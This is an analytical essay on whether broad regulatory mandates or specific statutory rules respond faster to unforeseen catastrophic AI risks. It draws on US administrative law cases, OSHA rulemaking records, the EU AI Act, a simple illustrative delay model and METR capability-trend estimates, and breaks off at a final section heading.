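# Broad Mandates and Specific Rules for AI Regulators: Which Adapts Faster to Catastrophic Risks

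## Broad mandates, specific rules and how to measure speed

A legislature regulating a dangerous technology must decide how much detail to write into the statute. It can pass a broad mandate, which states a goal or a general standard, such as preventing unreasonable risk, and leaves a government agency to decide what the standard requires. It can also write specific rules, whose content it fixes in advance as a list, a number or a named duty. Most regulatory statutes contain both. With artificial intelligence (AI), the choice matters most for catastrophic risks, meaning risks of mass harm, and especially for hazards that nobody had in mind when the statute passed. The question is which kind of law produces a working safeguard sooner once such a hazard appears.

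The question is pressing because AI changes much faster than legislation. Developers release models with new abilities every few months. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act passed in May 2024, after legislators had added duties for general-purpose models. An agency that already has a broad mandate can act without waiting for a new statute, but its procedures are also slow, and courts can overturn its actions.

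### What the statutes look like

The broadest common form of mandate is a general duty. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are causing or are "likely to cause death or serious physical harm". The clause names no chemical, machine or disease, so the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the act, can apply it to a danger that did not exist in 1970.

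A standard with listed factors gives the agency more direction. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can classify a general-purpose AI model as one with "systemic risk" after considering seven criteria in an annex. They include the model's number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the size and quality of its training data, its benchmark results and its number of users. The annex does not assign weights to the criteria.

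The AI Act also presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and so knows early whether the law will apply. The listed criteria can still cover a capable model that falls below the threshold.

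### Who fills in the content, and how precisely

Arguments about broad mandates often conflate who decides the content of a requirement with how precise that content is. The legislature, an agency, a standards body or the regulated company could decide the content. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) separates the two choices in a framework for regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. It places each requirement on a scale of precision, from "drive at a reasonable speed" to a limit of 70 miles per hour. It considers separately whether legislation, regulation or a voluntary standard should supply the detail.

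A broad mandate can lead to precise rules. Congress authorised OSHA to set standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, as Congressional Research Service's *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024) explains. Under this delegation, or grant of power to make binding decisions, OSHA chose a limit of two fibres per cubic centimetre for asbestos in workplace air.

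Firms and standards bodies can also fill in the detail. Financial firms in Britain must show that treating customers fairly is central to their business, and each firm works out what that requires. In the EU, a company that follows a standard from an officially appointed standards body is presumed to comply with the law. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined the models it covered by both computation and cost. An agency could have reset the computation threshold that applied from 2027, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million cost minimum.

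The distinction matters for speed because law can fall behind for different reasons. Legislatures are slow to act, and delegation helps with that. But precise numbers go out of date no matter who wrote them. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete too, and according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years. The executive branch had the power to update the number and still fell behind. From here on, "specific rule" means one the legislature wrote into the statute, unless stated otherwise.

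### How a US agency acts

US agencies make most of their binding rules by notice-and-comment rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments, considers them and issues a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication, or at least 60 days if it is a major rule, which broadly means one with a large economic effect. White House review typically adds several months for the most economically significant rules. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the time from proposal to final rule ranges from several months to several years.

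OSHA is one of the slower agencies. Szymendera (2022), in *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)*, cites a review of 59 significant OSHA standards issued between 1981 and 2010. On average, the agency took 93 months, nearly eight years, from the start of formal consideration to the finished standard, and 39 of those months came after it published a proposal. Harvard EELP (2025), an environmental and energy law programme, notes that an agency must generally go through the same steps to amend or repeal a rule as it did to issue it.

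An agency can issue a rule faster by skipping notice and comment if it finds "good cause" to regard them as "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It then usually issues an interim final rule, which binds from publication, and collects comments afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) finds that courts read the exception narrowly. One appeals court accepted immediate safety rules for helicopter flights in Hawaii after seven fatal accidents in nine months. Courts have been much less receptive to speculation about future harm, which makes the exception harder to use for a catastrophic risk before the first catastrophe. They also generally require that an agency claiming urgency did not create the emergency by its own delay.

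Agencies took fast routes of this kind for 128 of the 1,177 major rules published between January 2013 and January 2025, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study by Congress's audit office. These were interim or direct final rules, issued without a prior proposal. A direct final rule takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules. The COVID-19 pandemic accounts for 55 of the 128, and in the other years agencies issued two to ten such rules a year.

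Guidance is quicker still, because an agency can publish its interpretation of the law or a statement of policy without asking for comments. But guidance does not have the force of law, so a company that ignores it faces a penalty only if it also breaks the statute or a binding rule.

An agency can also act against a single firm. OSHA needs no new rule to enforce the general duty through citations, fines and orders to remove a hazard. Such an order applies to only one employer, so it works poorly against a hazard spread across thousands of workplaces. It may suit frontier AI better, since only a few companies build the most capable models.

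Some statutes also give regulators emergency authority to act at once on a stated finding. OSHA may issue an emergency temporary standard if workers face "grave danger" from a toxic substance or a new hazard and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect on publication, and OSHA is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months. According to Szymendera's list, OSHA has used this power 11 times. Courts blocked five of the standards entirely and struck out part of a sixth. Three others went unchallenged, and a court refused to suspend another. The remaining one, a COVID-19 standard for health care employers, took effect in June 2021. OSHA withdrew most of it that December because it had not finished a permanent version in time.

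That record was once better. OSHA issued an emergency standard for acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical, in January 1978 and a permanent one that October. It has turned an emergency standard into a permanent one five times, each within a year and all before 1980. Congress and the courts have since added steps to OSHA's rulemaking, and six months is now far too short to produce a permanent standard.

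Courts can review all the binding forms of action. Anyone harmed by an OSHA standard has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. The petition does not suspend the standard, but the court may stay it. Judges examine whether the agency followed the required procedure, gave adequate reasons and had authority from Congress. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The nondelegation and major questions doctrines further limit what an agency may do with a vague grant of power.

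EU legislation can empower the European Commission to adopt delegated acts, which supplement or amend "non-essential" parts of the legislation itself. A US agency, by contrast, can make rules under a statute but cannot change the statute's words. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use delegated acts to change the 10^25 threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. A delegated act enters into force only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of member states objects within a period that the legislation sets.

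### Timing a response

Five dates make it possible to compare cases as different as a poisonous medicine and an AI model: when the first public evidence of the hazard appeared, when the agency claimed authority to regulate it, when a binding act was adopted, when that act took effect, and when a court or the legislature decided whether it would stand. If the legislature responds with its own statute, there is no agency claim, so the second date doesn't apply. Response time is the time from the first public evidence of a hazard to a binding safeguard in force. Lasting response time runs from the same evidence until a safeguard has survived in court or the legislature has confirmed it.

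OSHA's other pandemic measure shows why both figures are needed. In November 2021 the agency used its emergency power to make employers with 100 or more workers require vaccination or weekly testing.

| Date | OSHA's vaccination-or-test standard |
|---|---|
| First public evidence | 21 January 2020, when US health officials announced the country's first COVID-19 case |
| Claim of power | 5 November 2021, in the preamble to the standard |
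| Binding act | 5 November 2021 |
| Entry into force | 5 November 2021, with duties phased in until 4 January 2022 |
| Fate | Stayed by an appeals court on 6 November; stay lifted on 17 December; stayed again by the Supreme Court on 13 January 2022 |

The response time is a little over 21 months. The Supreme Court concluded that OSHA probably lacked the authority, because Congress had empowered it to set workplace safety standards and not what the Court called "broad public health measures", so there is no lasting response time. OSHA had promised that until 10 January it would not cite employers who were trying in good faith to comply, so those employers faced a threat of penalties for only three days.

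Choosing the first date takes some judgement. OSHA based its emergency finding partly on the Delta variant, which became dominant in the United States in the summer of 2021, and measuring from then gives a delay of about four months. The earlier start is fairer for comparing legal designs, because they should be judged partly on how quickly regulators recognise a hazard.

Measuring the response time of existing laws also requires a convention. A general duty covers every new hazard from the first day, at least on paper, but doesn't specify what to do about it, so its response time runs until an agency or court applies it to the hazard in a binding way. An existing rule can be faster if its wording already covers the hazard and its requirements are clear. California's workplace regulator had required respirators for health care workers exposed to airborne diseases since 2009, and the rule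 covered COVID-19 patients without amendment, so its response time was zero. This was a specific rule written by an agency, and it illustrates that precision slows a response only when the drafters failed to anticipate the hazard.

The measure also misses safeguards that companies adopt without an order, so a table of binding acts can show only inaction even when companies are reducing a hazard. In 2006 two unions asked OSHA for an emergency standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring that researchers had linked to severe lung disease in workers. OSHA later told government auditors that it might have been able to show grave danger, but that an emergency standard was harder to justify as necessary because food companies were already reducing or removing the chemical.

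A short response time is also not a success in itself, because haste can produce mistakes. OSHA issued an emergency standard on organophosphorus pesticides on 1 May 1973, amended it within two months and lost it in court the following year. But a standard can lose in court even when the danger is real. Asbestos is deadly, yet judges blocked the emergency asbestos standard of 1983, partly because OSHA had not adequately supported its estimate that six months of exposure would eventually kill 80 workers. Court outcomes show whether a safeguard was legally durable, but its effect on harm needs separate evidence.

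The fast procedures can just as easily remove protection. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, describe a July 2025 interim rule that the Environmental Protection Agency used to postpone pollution limits for iron and steel plants immediately, without taking comments first. Opponents sued that month. The agency took comments afterwards and issued a final rule in December. In July 2026 the appeals court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot, reasoning that it could no longer offer meaningful relief even if the agency had lacked good cause to skip prior comment. A measure can thus outlast a lawsuit without a judge approving it, so its survival is weaker evidence of soundness than a ruling on the merits would be.

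Hart-Curran and Kranz also report that in April 2025 the Department of Energy repealed a rule on water flow in shower heads, one week after the president told it to. The department took no comments and gave no reason beyond the president's directive. The stakes were low, but the same method would be much more worrying in a decision about which AI models may operate.

A regulator can introduce a rule on time and still change very little. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official emissions tests because the company had installed software that detected a test and reduced emissions only while the test was running.

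## The arguments for and against broad mandates being faster

A broad mandate postpones the work of deciding what a safety law should require, which takes time and money. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between rules and standards as a question of when to spend that time and money. A rule's content is settled before people act, whereas a court or agency settles a standard's content afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to use because each firm must guess what the standard means and officials must decide it again in each case. When thousands of firms do the same thing every day, settling the content once, in advance, is cheaper. When the conduct is rare or takes many forms, most of the effort of drafting detailed rules is wasted.

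A legislature cannot write a specific rule for a hazard that nobody foresees. A broad standard can cover such a hazard, but it does little to prevent a catastrophe if its meaning is settled only after people act. An agency can address this problem by interpreting the standard after the statute passes and before anyone gets hurt.

Katharina Pistor and Chenggang Xu made a similar case for regulators in *Incomplete Law* (2003). They argued that no legislature can foresee every case, so every statute leaves some lawmaking for later, and someone must have the power to do it. Courts act only when somebody sues, usually after the harm has occurred, while a regulator can investigate, write rules and stop an activity beforehand. Pistor and Xu preferred regulators where the expected harm is large and officials can describe the dangerous conduct well enough to regulate it at reasonable cost. An AI catastrophe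 would meet the first condition, but the dangerous conduct may be hard to describe while the hazard is still new.

Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, illustrates the choice between specific and broad rules with a US rule that barred commercial airline pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday. The rule was easy to understand, but it grounded some safe pilots and may have let some dangerous younger ones fly. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems closer to the rule's purpose, but people would disagree about what it meant. Detailed tables of age, blood pressure, eyesight and flying hours might be clear and accurate but would be laborious to apply. Adding a list of factors to the vague version helps little unless the drafter also says how much weight each one carries. The EU's AI Act lists criteria for systemic risk without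 giving their weights.

A legislature or agency can amend a precise rule that turns out to be wrong, but Diver notes that amendment is costly and that society bears the losses in the meantime. This is the core of the argument that broad mandates adapt faster. Diver also expects legislatures to favour vague wording, because members who disagree about the details can still agree to forbid unreasonable risk. A broad mandate may therefore pass sooner, but the agency then has to settle the disagreement.

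### Why an agency may be slow even with broad powers

An agency with broad powers may not use them. The Federal Reserve, for example, left its power over abusive mortgage lending largely unused for years before the 2008 financial crisis. Agencies may hold back because their staff is limited, because a costly rule attracts complaints at once, and because a disaster that has not happened has no victims to demand action.

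Companies can also gain so much influence over an agency that it serves their interests, which scholars call capture. The danger is greater when the companies hold most of the expertise, as they do in frontier AI. A vague mandate makes capture harder to notice, because outsiders cannot point to a missed deadline or an ignored limit. But companies also lobby legislatures, so writing the details into the statute does not remove their influence.

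Vague duties can make companies slower to adopt safeguards. Diver suggests that a clear rule may get more voluntary compliance, partly because officials can easily prove violations. A company with a duty to keep risks "reasonable" can wait for guidance. It can also argue that a safeguard would cost too much, and it knows its costs better than the regulator does. A cautious company might instead adopt safeguards early because it cannot tell where the limit lies.

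Lawsuits also cause delay. A vague statute gives companies more to argue about, and recent Supreme Court decisions have improved their chances of winning. An agency that expects a challenge may also spend years building its case before it issues a rule.

### How long rulemaking takes

Legal scholars use the term ossification for the claim that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many steps to rulemaking that agencies take years to issue a rule or give up on it. In 2009 GAO examined 16 rules as case studies and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In a letter to the White House budget director, Congressman Towns (2009) gave some of the averages by agency: about one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. The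 Securities and Exchange Commission is independent and, unlike the other two, did not have to go through White House review. A sample of 16 rules on very different subjects cannot show whether the review caused the difference.

Larger studies suggest the opposite. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that its results "largely disconfirm the ossification thesis". Procedural requirements seemed to speed rules up, although this effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) extended the challenge to the years 1950 to 1990. *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) cites an earlier study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

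GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* replies that the right test is whether agencies can carry out their missions, and that many specialists in particular agencies think delay hinders that work. The objection to relying on averages is fair, but the specialists' opinions do not measure how much of the delay comes from procedure.

Estimates of how long rulemaking takes differ largely because they cover different kinds of rules. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of 13 months across agencies. The EPA's air office typically needed two and a half years for a significant rule, and four OSHA rules took an average of a decade from proposal to completion. The article attributes OSHA's pace partly to the fact that industry almost always opposes its rules. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, puts the average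 for economically significant rules at 2.4 years, and at 3.4 years for those that agencies finished in 2015. A rule that restricted the most capable AI models would be expensive and contested, so the figures for OSHA and for major rules are probably a better guide than the 13-month median.

Even those figures may be too low, because counting from the proposal leaves out the preparation, which took OSHA more than half of its 93-month average. Studies of finished rules also miss the ones that an agency never attempted. In *Ossification's Demise*, Johnson found that the EPA generally finished the rules in the study within one and a half to two years, and that the most demanding procedures added little time. But Johnson points out that the EPA could have produced the same result by avoiding notice and comment for its most contentious rules.

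A legislature can try to prevent delay by attaching a deadline to a broad mandate. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), Gersen and O'Connell argued that an agency hurrying to meet a deadline may neglect other work or skip public comment before issuing a rule. Deadlines can also fail, as OSHA's six-month limit for replacing emergency standards has since 1980.

### Starting with principles and moving towards rules

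Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with broad principles for frontier AI, such as a duty to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". Regulators and independent experts would closely supervise how developers comply. For example, before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Meanwhile, governments would build their own expertise and replace principles with rules as good practice became clear. Some requirements could be rules from the start, such as a list of the information developers must report.

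Their argument rests on seven assumptions, which evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports to different degrees.

1. The risks are poorly understood and evolve quickly. This still looks right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what to make of it.

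2. Many safety practices are at an early stage. That remains true of testing, on which many other safeguards depend. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that getting two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

3. Developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. The evidence is mixed. Developers have the models and the money, but METR, an outside group, created one of the best-known measures of AI ability.

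4. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Anthropic removed material from METR's assessment because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Competition clearly affects what companies disclose, although keeping such methods secret might also benefit the public. Schuett and colleagues admit that this assumption does not favour either approach. Companies might abuse the freedom that principles give them, but they might also game precise rules, as Volkswagen did.

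5. Regulators have limited expertise and information. The METR assessment supports the point about information, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had to accept the redactions as a condition of the work. A regulator with investigative powers could demand the evidence, so this problem depends partly on what the statute says.

6. Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. This may be true, but judging is also hard. A regulator reviewing a safety case could end up as unsure as METR was, even with expert staff and good access.

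7. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The largest can afford it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions Anthropic's "blockbuster" stock market flotation. Money pays for lawyers and engineers, but a rich company can still postpone a safeguard until the regulator says what it wants.

The evidence therefore supports the argument against fixing detailed rules too early more than the argument for trusting the regulator's judgement. Schuett and colleagues would prefer more rules if adequate safety measures already existed, if outsiders could innovate as well as developers, and if legal certainty were a central aim. US nuclear regulation largely began with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later became more principle-based. A regulator's speed also depends heavily on whether it is willing to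 act and whether courts will let it, but none of the seven assumptions covers either question.

### A simple model of the delay

A small model can show how these arguments interact. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a new hazard appears. Under a broad mandate, the agency takes *a* months to act. The agency declines to act, or a court blocks it, with probability *s*, in which case the legislature needs another *L* months to pass a new law. The expected delay is *a* + *sL*. Under a specific rule, the existing text covers the hazard with probability *q*. Applying the rule takes *c* months, and if the text does not cover the hazard, the legislature needs another *L* months to change it. The expected delay is *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*.

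The table starts with *a* = 12, *c* = 2, *L* = 60, *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, and then changes the values shown.

| Case | Broad mandate (months) | Specific rule (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 24 | 32 |
| Agency fails more often (*s* = 0.5) | 42 | 32 |
| Agency fails more often and the text never covers the hazard (*s* = 0.5, *q* = 0) | 42 | 62 |
| Slow agency (*a* = 48) | 60 | 32 |
| Fast legislature (*L* = 12) | 14 | 8 |

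The two delays are equal when *s* = 1 − *q* − (*a* − *c*)/*L*. The starting values give *s* = 1/3, so the broad mandate is faster if the agency fails less than a third of the time. For a hazard that nobody foresaw, *q* is probably low, although old wording sometimes covers a new danger, as California's respirator rule did. If *q* is zero, the broad mandate is faster if the agency fails less than five-sixths of the time.

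A slow agency can lose this advantage. If *a* were OSHA's average of 93 months, the broad mandate would be slower even if the agency never failed, because passing and applying a new law takes only 62 months in the model. A faster legislature also narrows the gap. The EU passed the AI Act about 37 months after the Commission proposed it, and with *L* = 37 the starting case is almost a tie, at 19 months against 21.

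Averages also don't show the worst outcomes, which are especially important for catastrophic risks. In the starting case, the broad mandate is faster on average but has the longer worst case. It takes 12 months if it works and 72 if it fails, while the specific rule takes two months if it covers the hazard and 62 if it does not.

Under the model's assumptions, the legislature starts work only after the agency has failed. In practice it could start earlier, or it could do nothing for years because it believes the agency has the problem under control.

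### Comparing the delay with AI progress

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI "time horizons" are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double between six and seven times during the model's 24-month delay, roughly a hundredfold increase. They would double nearly nine times in 32 months and nearly twelve times in 42. The trend may not last that long, but even a 13-month rulemaking would allow more than three doublings.

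A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take skilled people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt a set of tasks to establish how long each takes. Researchers then test an AI system on the same tasks and fit a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It does not measure how long the system can work on its own. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the November update added longer and more open-ended ones.

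The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different ways of handling the human completion times. But a systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

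Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. According to Newsroom America, models tried to design new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if reliability is at least 98%.

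The danger a model poses depends on its time horizon, but also on whether it can help with something harmful, who can use it, how well its safeguards work and what it tends to do without supervision. A doubling of the time horizon therefore does not mean a doubling of danger. A small improvement in a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in critical software could create a new catastrophic risk, while a much larger improvement in routine programming might not.

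## How US courts limit broad mandates

In the United States, the risk that a court blocks an agency, which is part of the probability *s* in the model, depends heavily on how Congress worded the mandate. Judges can strike down a statute for giving away too much of Congress's power, but they almost never do. More often they leave the statute in place and rule that it does not authorise the agency's action.

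### The nondelegation doctrine

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not transfer that power, but it may let officials use judgement in carrying out its laws. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court set the test that Congress must give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. The justices unanimously found that Congress had done so in a law that let the president adjust import duties to equalise production costs at home and abroad.

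In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down two parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal statute, because they gave the president too much discretion. One let him ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, with no guidance on when to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with almost no limit on their content. The Court has not struck down a delegation to the executive branch on this ground since.

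*Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) shows that a mandate can be valid even when Congress gives little guidance. The Supreme Court upheld an instruction to the EPA to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". It added that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's power reaches the whole economy than when the agency is defining a term such as "country elevator", a type of grain storage facility. It also ruled that an agency cannot make an invalid delegation valid by promising to read its own powers narrowly.

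By 2019 the "intelligible principle" test looked vulnerable. In *Gundy v. United States* the Court voted 5–3 to uphold the attorney general's power to apply a sex-offender registration law to people convicted before it passed. Justice Alito supplied the fifth vote but was willing to reconsider the test. Justice Gorsuch, joined by two others, argued in dissent that Congress must make the policy decisions when it regulates private conduct, though it may let the executive fill in details or find the facts on which a rule depends.

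The Supreme Court decided the next major challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Under a 1996 statute, telephone carriers pay into a fund that subsidises communications for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much they pay, and for the first quarter of 2022 it set the rate at 25.2% of revenue. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax without limiting the amount.

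Six justices upheld the statute. Justice Kagan, writing for them, asked whether Congress had made clear what general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. Congress had required "sufficient" contributions, a word she read as both a minimum and a maximum, and it had identified who should benefit. It had described the subsidised service as "an evolving level" that the FCC should update as technology advanced, but the FCC could fund only services that were essential, affordable and widely used. This is encouraging for AI legislation because it means Congress can let an agency adapt to technical change if it sets the criteria for doing so.

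The challengers wanted a numerical limit on the money. The majority replied that courts would then uphold a law with an enormous cap but strike down one with tight limits expressed in words. By the same reasoning, a compute threshold like the one in the EU's AI Act would not by itself make a delegation of power to an AI regulator valid.

In the same ruling, the Court allowed a private company to prepare the financial projections behind the FCC's rate because the FCC has the final say. An AI agency could likewise take advice from a testing organisation or a standards body, but it would have to make the binding decisions itself.

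Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have required Congress to set the tax rate, or perhaps a cap on it. His complaint that the FCC had to choose its programmes from a "mash" of factors and principles resembles Diver's objection to unweighted lists of factors.

The nondelegation doctrine is therefore weak, but courts could still use it. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that no precedent prevents the Supreme Court from using it to strike down a law in future. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that lower courts may develop the principle that Congress must give more guidance when it grants wider powers. Under that principle, a general AI regulator would need more guidance than most agencies because its powers would be very wide.

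### Reading statutes narrowly

Judges who doubt that a delegation is constitutional usually interpret it narrowly instead of striking it down. In 1978 OSHA cut the workplace limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million to one. The Supreme Court threw out the new limit in 1980. Four justices read the statute as requiring OSHA to find a significant risk first, partly because a broader reading might have made the delegation unconstitutional. Only Justice Rehnquist would have struck down the provision. The statute survived, but workers did not get the lower limit until OSHA adopted it again in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

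In *Consumers' Research*, Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that two newer developments, the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* deference, had eased many of the worries about broad delegations. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

In 2024, *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. But judges must still respect discretion that Congress grants to an agency. Congress can grant it by authorising the agency to define a particular term or fill in the details of a scheme, or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". The court then decides how far the discretion extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within it.

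Congress could keep an AI statute up to date by explicitly letting an agency revise the statute's definitions. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives the example of the federal pesticide law, in which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the EPA declares to be one. Congress could give an AI agency similar power over the term "frontier AI" and let it publish updates as interim final rules. An agency that wrote its own definition without such permission could face a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

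### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. A broad phrase that could literally cover the action is not enough. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), when it stopped the Food and Drug Administration from regulating cigarettes.

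OSHA's vaccination-or-test standard shows how quickly judges can end an emergency measure. President Biden announced the plan on 9 September 2021. OSHA published the standard 57 days later, and the Supreme Court stayed it 126 days after the announcement. The standard was free of any stay for only about four weeks between its publication and the Supreme Court's order. OSHA withdrew it within two weeks of that order.

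The standard applied to about 84 million workers, and OSHA estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The six justices in the majority reasoned that people could catch COVID-19 at home, at school or at a sports event as well as at work, and that OSHA had never adopted such a broad public health measure in half a century. They suggested that OSHA could still regulate workplaces with special risks, such as laboratories handling the virus. The dissenters answered that Congress had told OSHA to protect workers from grave danger caused by new hazards, and that the virus was plainly new and dangerous.

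On the day of that ruling, the Court also voted 5–4 to allow a vaccination requirement for staff at health facilities that take money from Medicare or Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. The health department had published the requirement on the same date as OSHA's standard, under its power to set conditions for patients' health and safety. Both agencies relied on broadly worded powers to address the same hazard, but the health department already regulated infection control in hospitals, and its requirement covered far fewer people. A broad mandate is safer in court when the agency uses it for the kind of work it already does.

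In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied the major questions doctrine to climate policy. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In its 2015 Clean Power Plan, the EPA counted a shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power as part of that system. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that Congress had not clearly authorised the EPA to do so. He noted that the EPA had previously based such limits on ways to make each plant run more cleanly, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programmes. The majority wanted Congress to decide how the country should generate its electricity, or to delegate that decision clearly.

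Kagan replied in dissent that Congress had chosen broad language on purpose. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) quotes her explanation that Congress delegates broadly "so an agency can respond, appropriately and commensurately, to new and big problems". She argued that legislators know they cannot foresee everything, so they give experts the power to deal with problems as they arise. She accused the majority of overriding that choice.

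Her argument is especially strong for unforeseen hazards. The majority treated a lack of precedent as a warning sign, but an agency facing a new hazard will often have to do something it has never done before. The majority's worry is also reasonable, because an agency can describe almost any large policy as a response to a new problem.

The Clean Power Plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016 and did not rule on the EPA's authority until more than six years later. By then power companies had already met the plan's emissions target for 2030, largely because gas and renewable energy had become cheaper.

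### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court considered whether a president can do more under a statute written for emergencies. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. On 20 February 2026, six justices ruled that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them.

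Only three of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. They refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, partly because emergency powers give presidents a reason to find emergencies. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous".

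That may be too strong for a domestic AI regulator. In a dissent that Thomas and Alito joined, Kavanaugh argued for exempting foreign affairs from the doctrine, which he had endorsed for domestic matters in *Consumers' Research*. Six justices would probably still apply it to an agency that regulates companies at home.

How the doctrine applies to national security is less settled. Kavanaugh had noted in 2025 that the Court had never applied it in that area, while Roberts relied on the Constitution's grant of power over peacetime tariffs to Congress alone. A president who blocked foreign access to a dangerous model would therefore have a better argument than one who used an emergency statute to license AI training inside the United States. Export restrictions such as the 2026 order against two Anthropic models are in this unsettled area.

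Whether judges suspend a measure during a lawsuit can matter as much as who eventually wins. In the tariff case, the first unlawful tariffs began in February 2025 and stayed in force for about a year while the lawsuits proceeded, and the government collected more than $200 billion. By contrast, an appeals court suspended OSHA's standard after one day.

### Who would control an AI regulator

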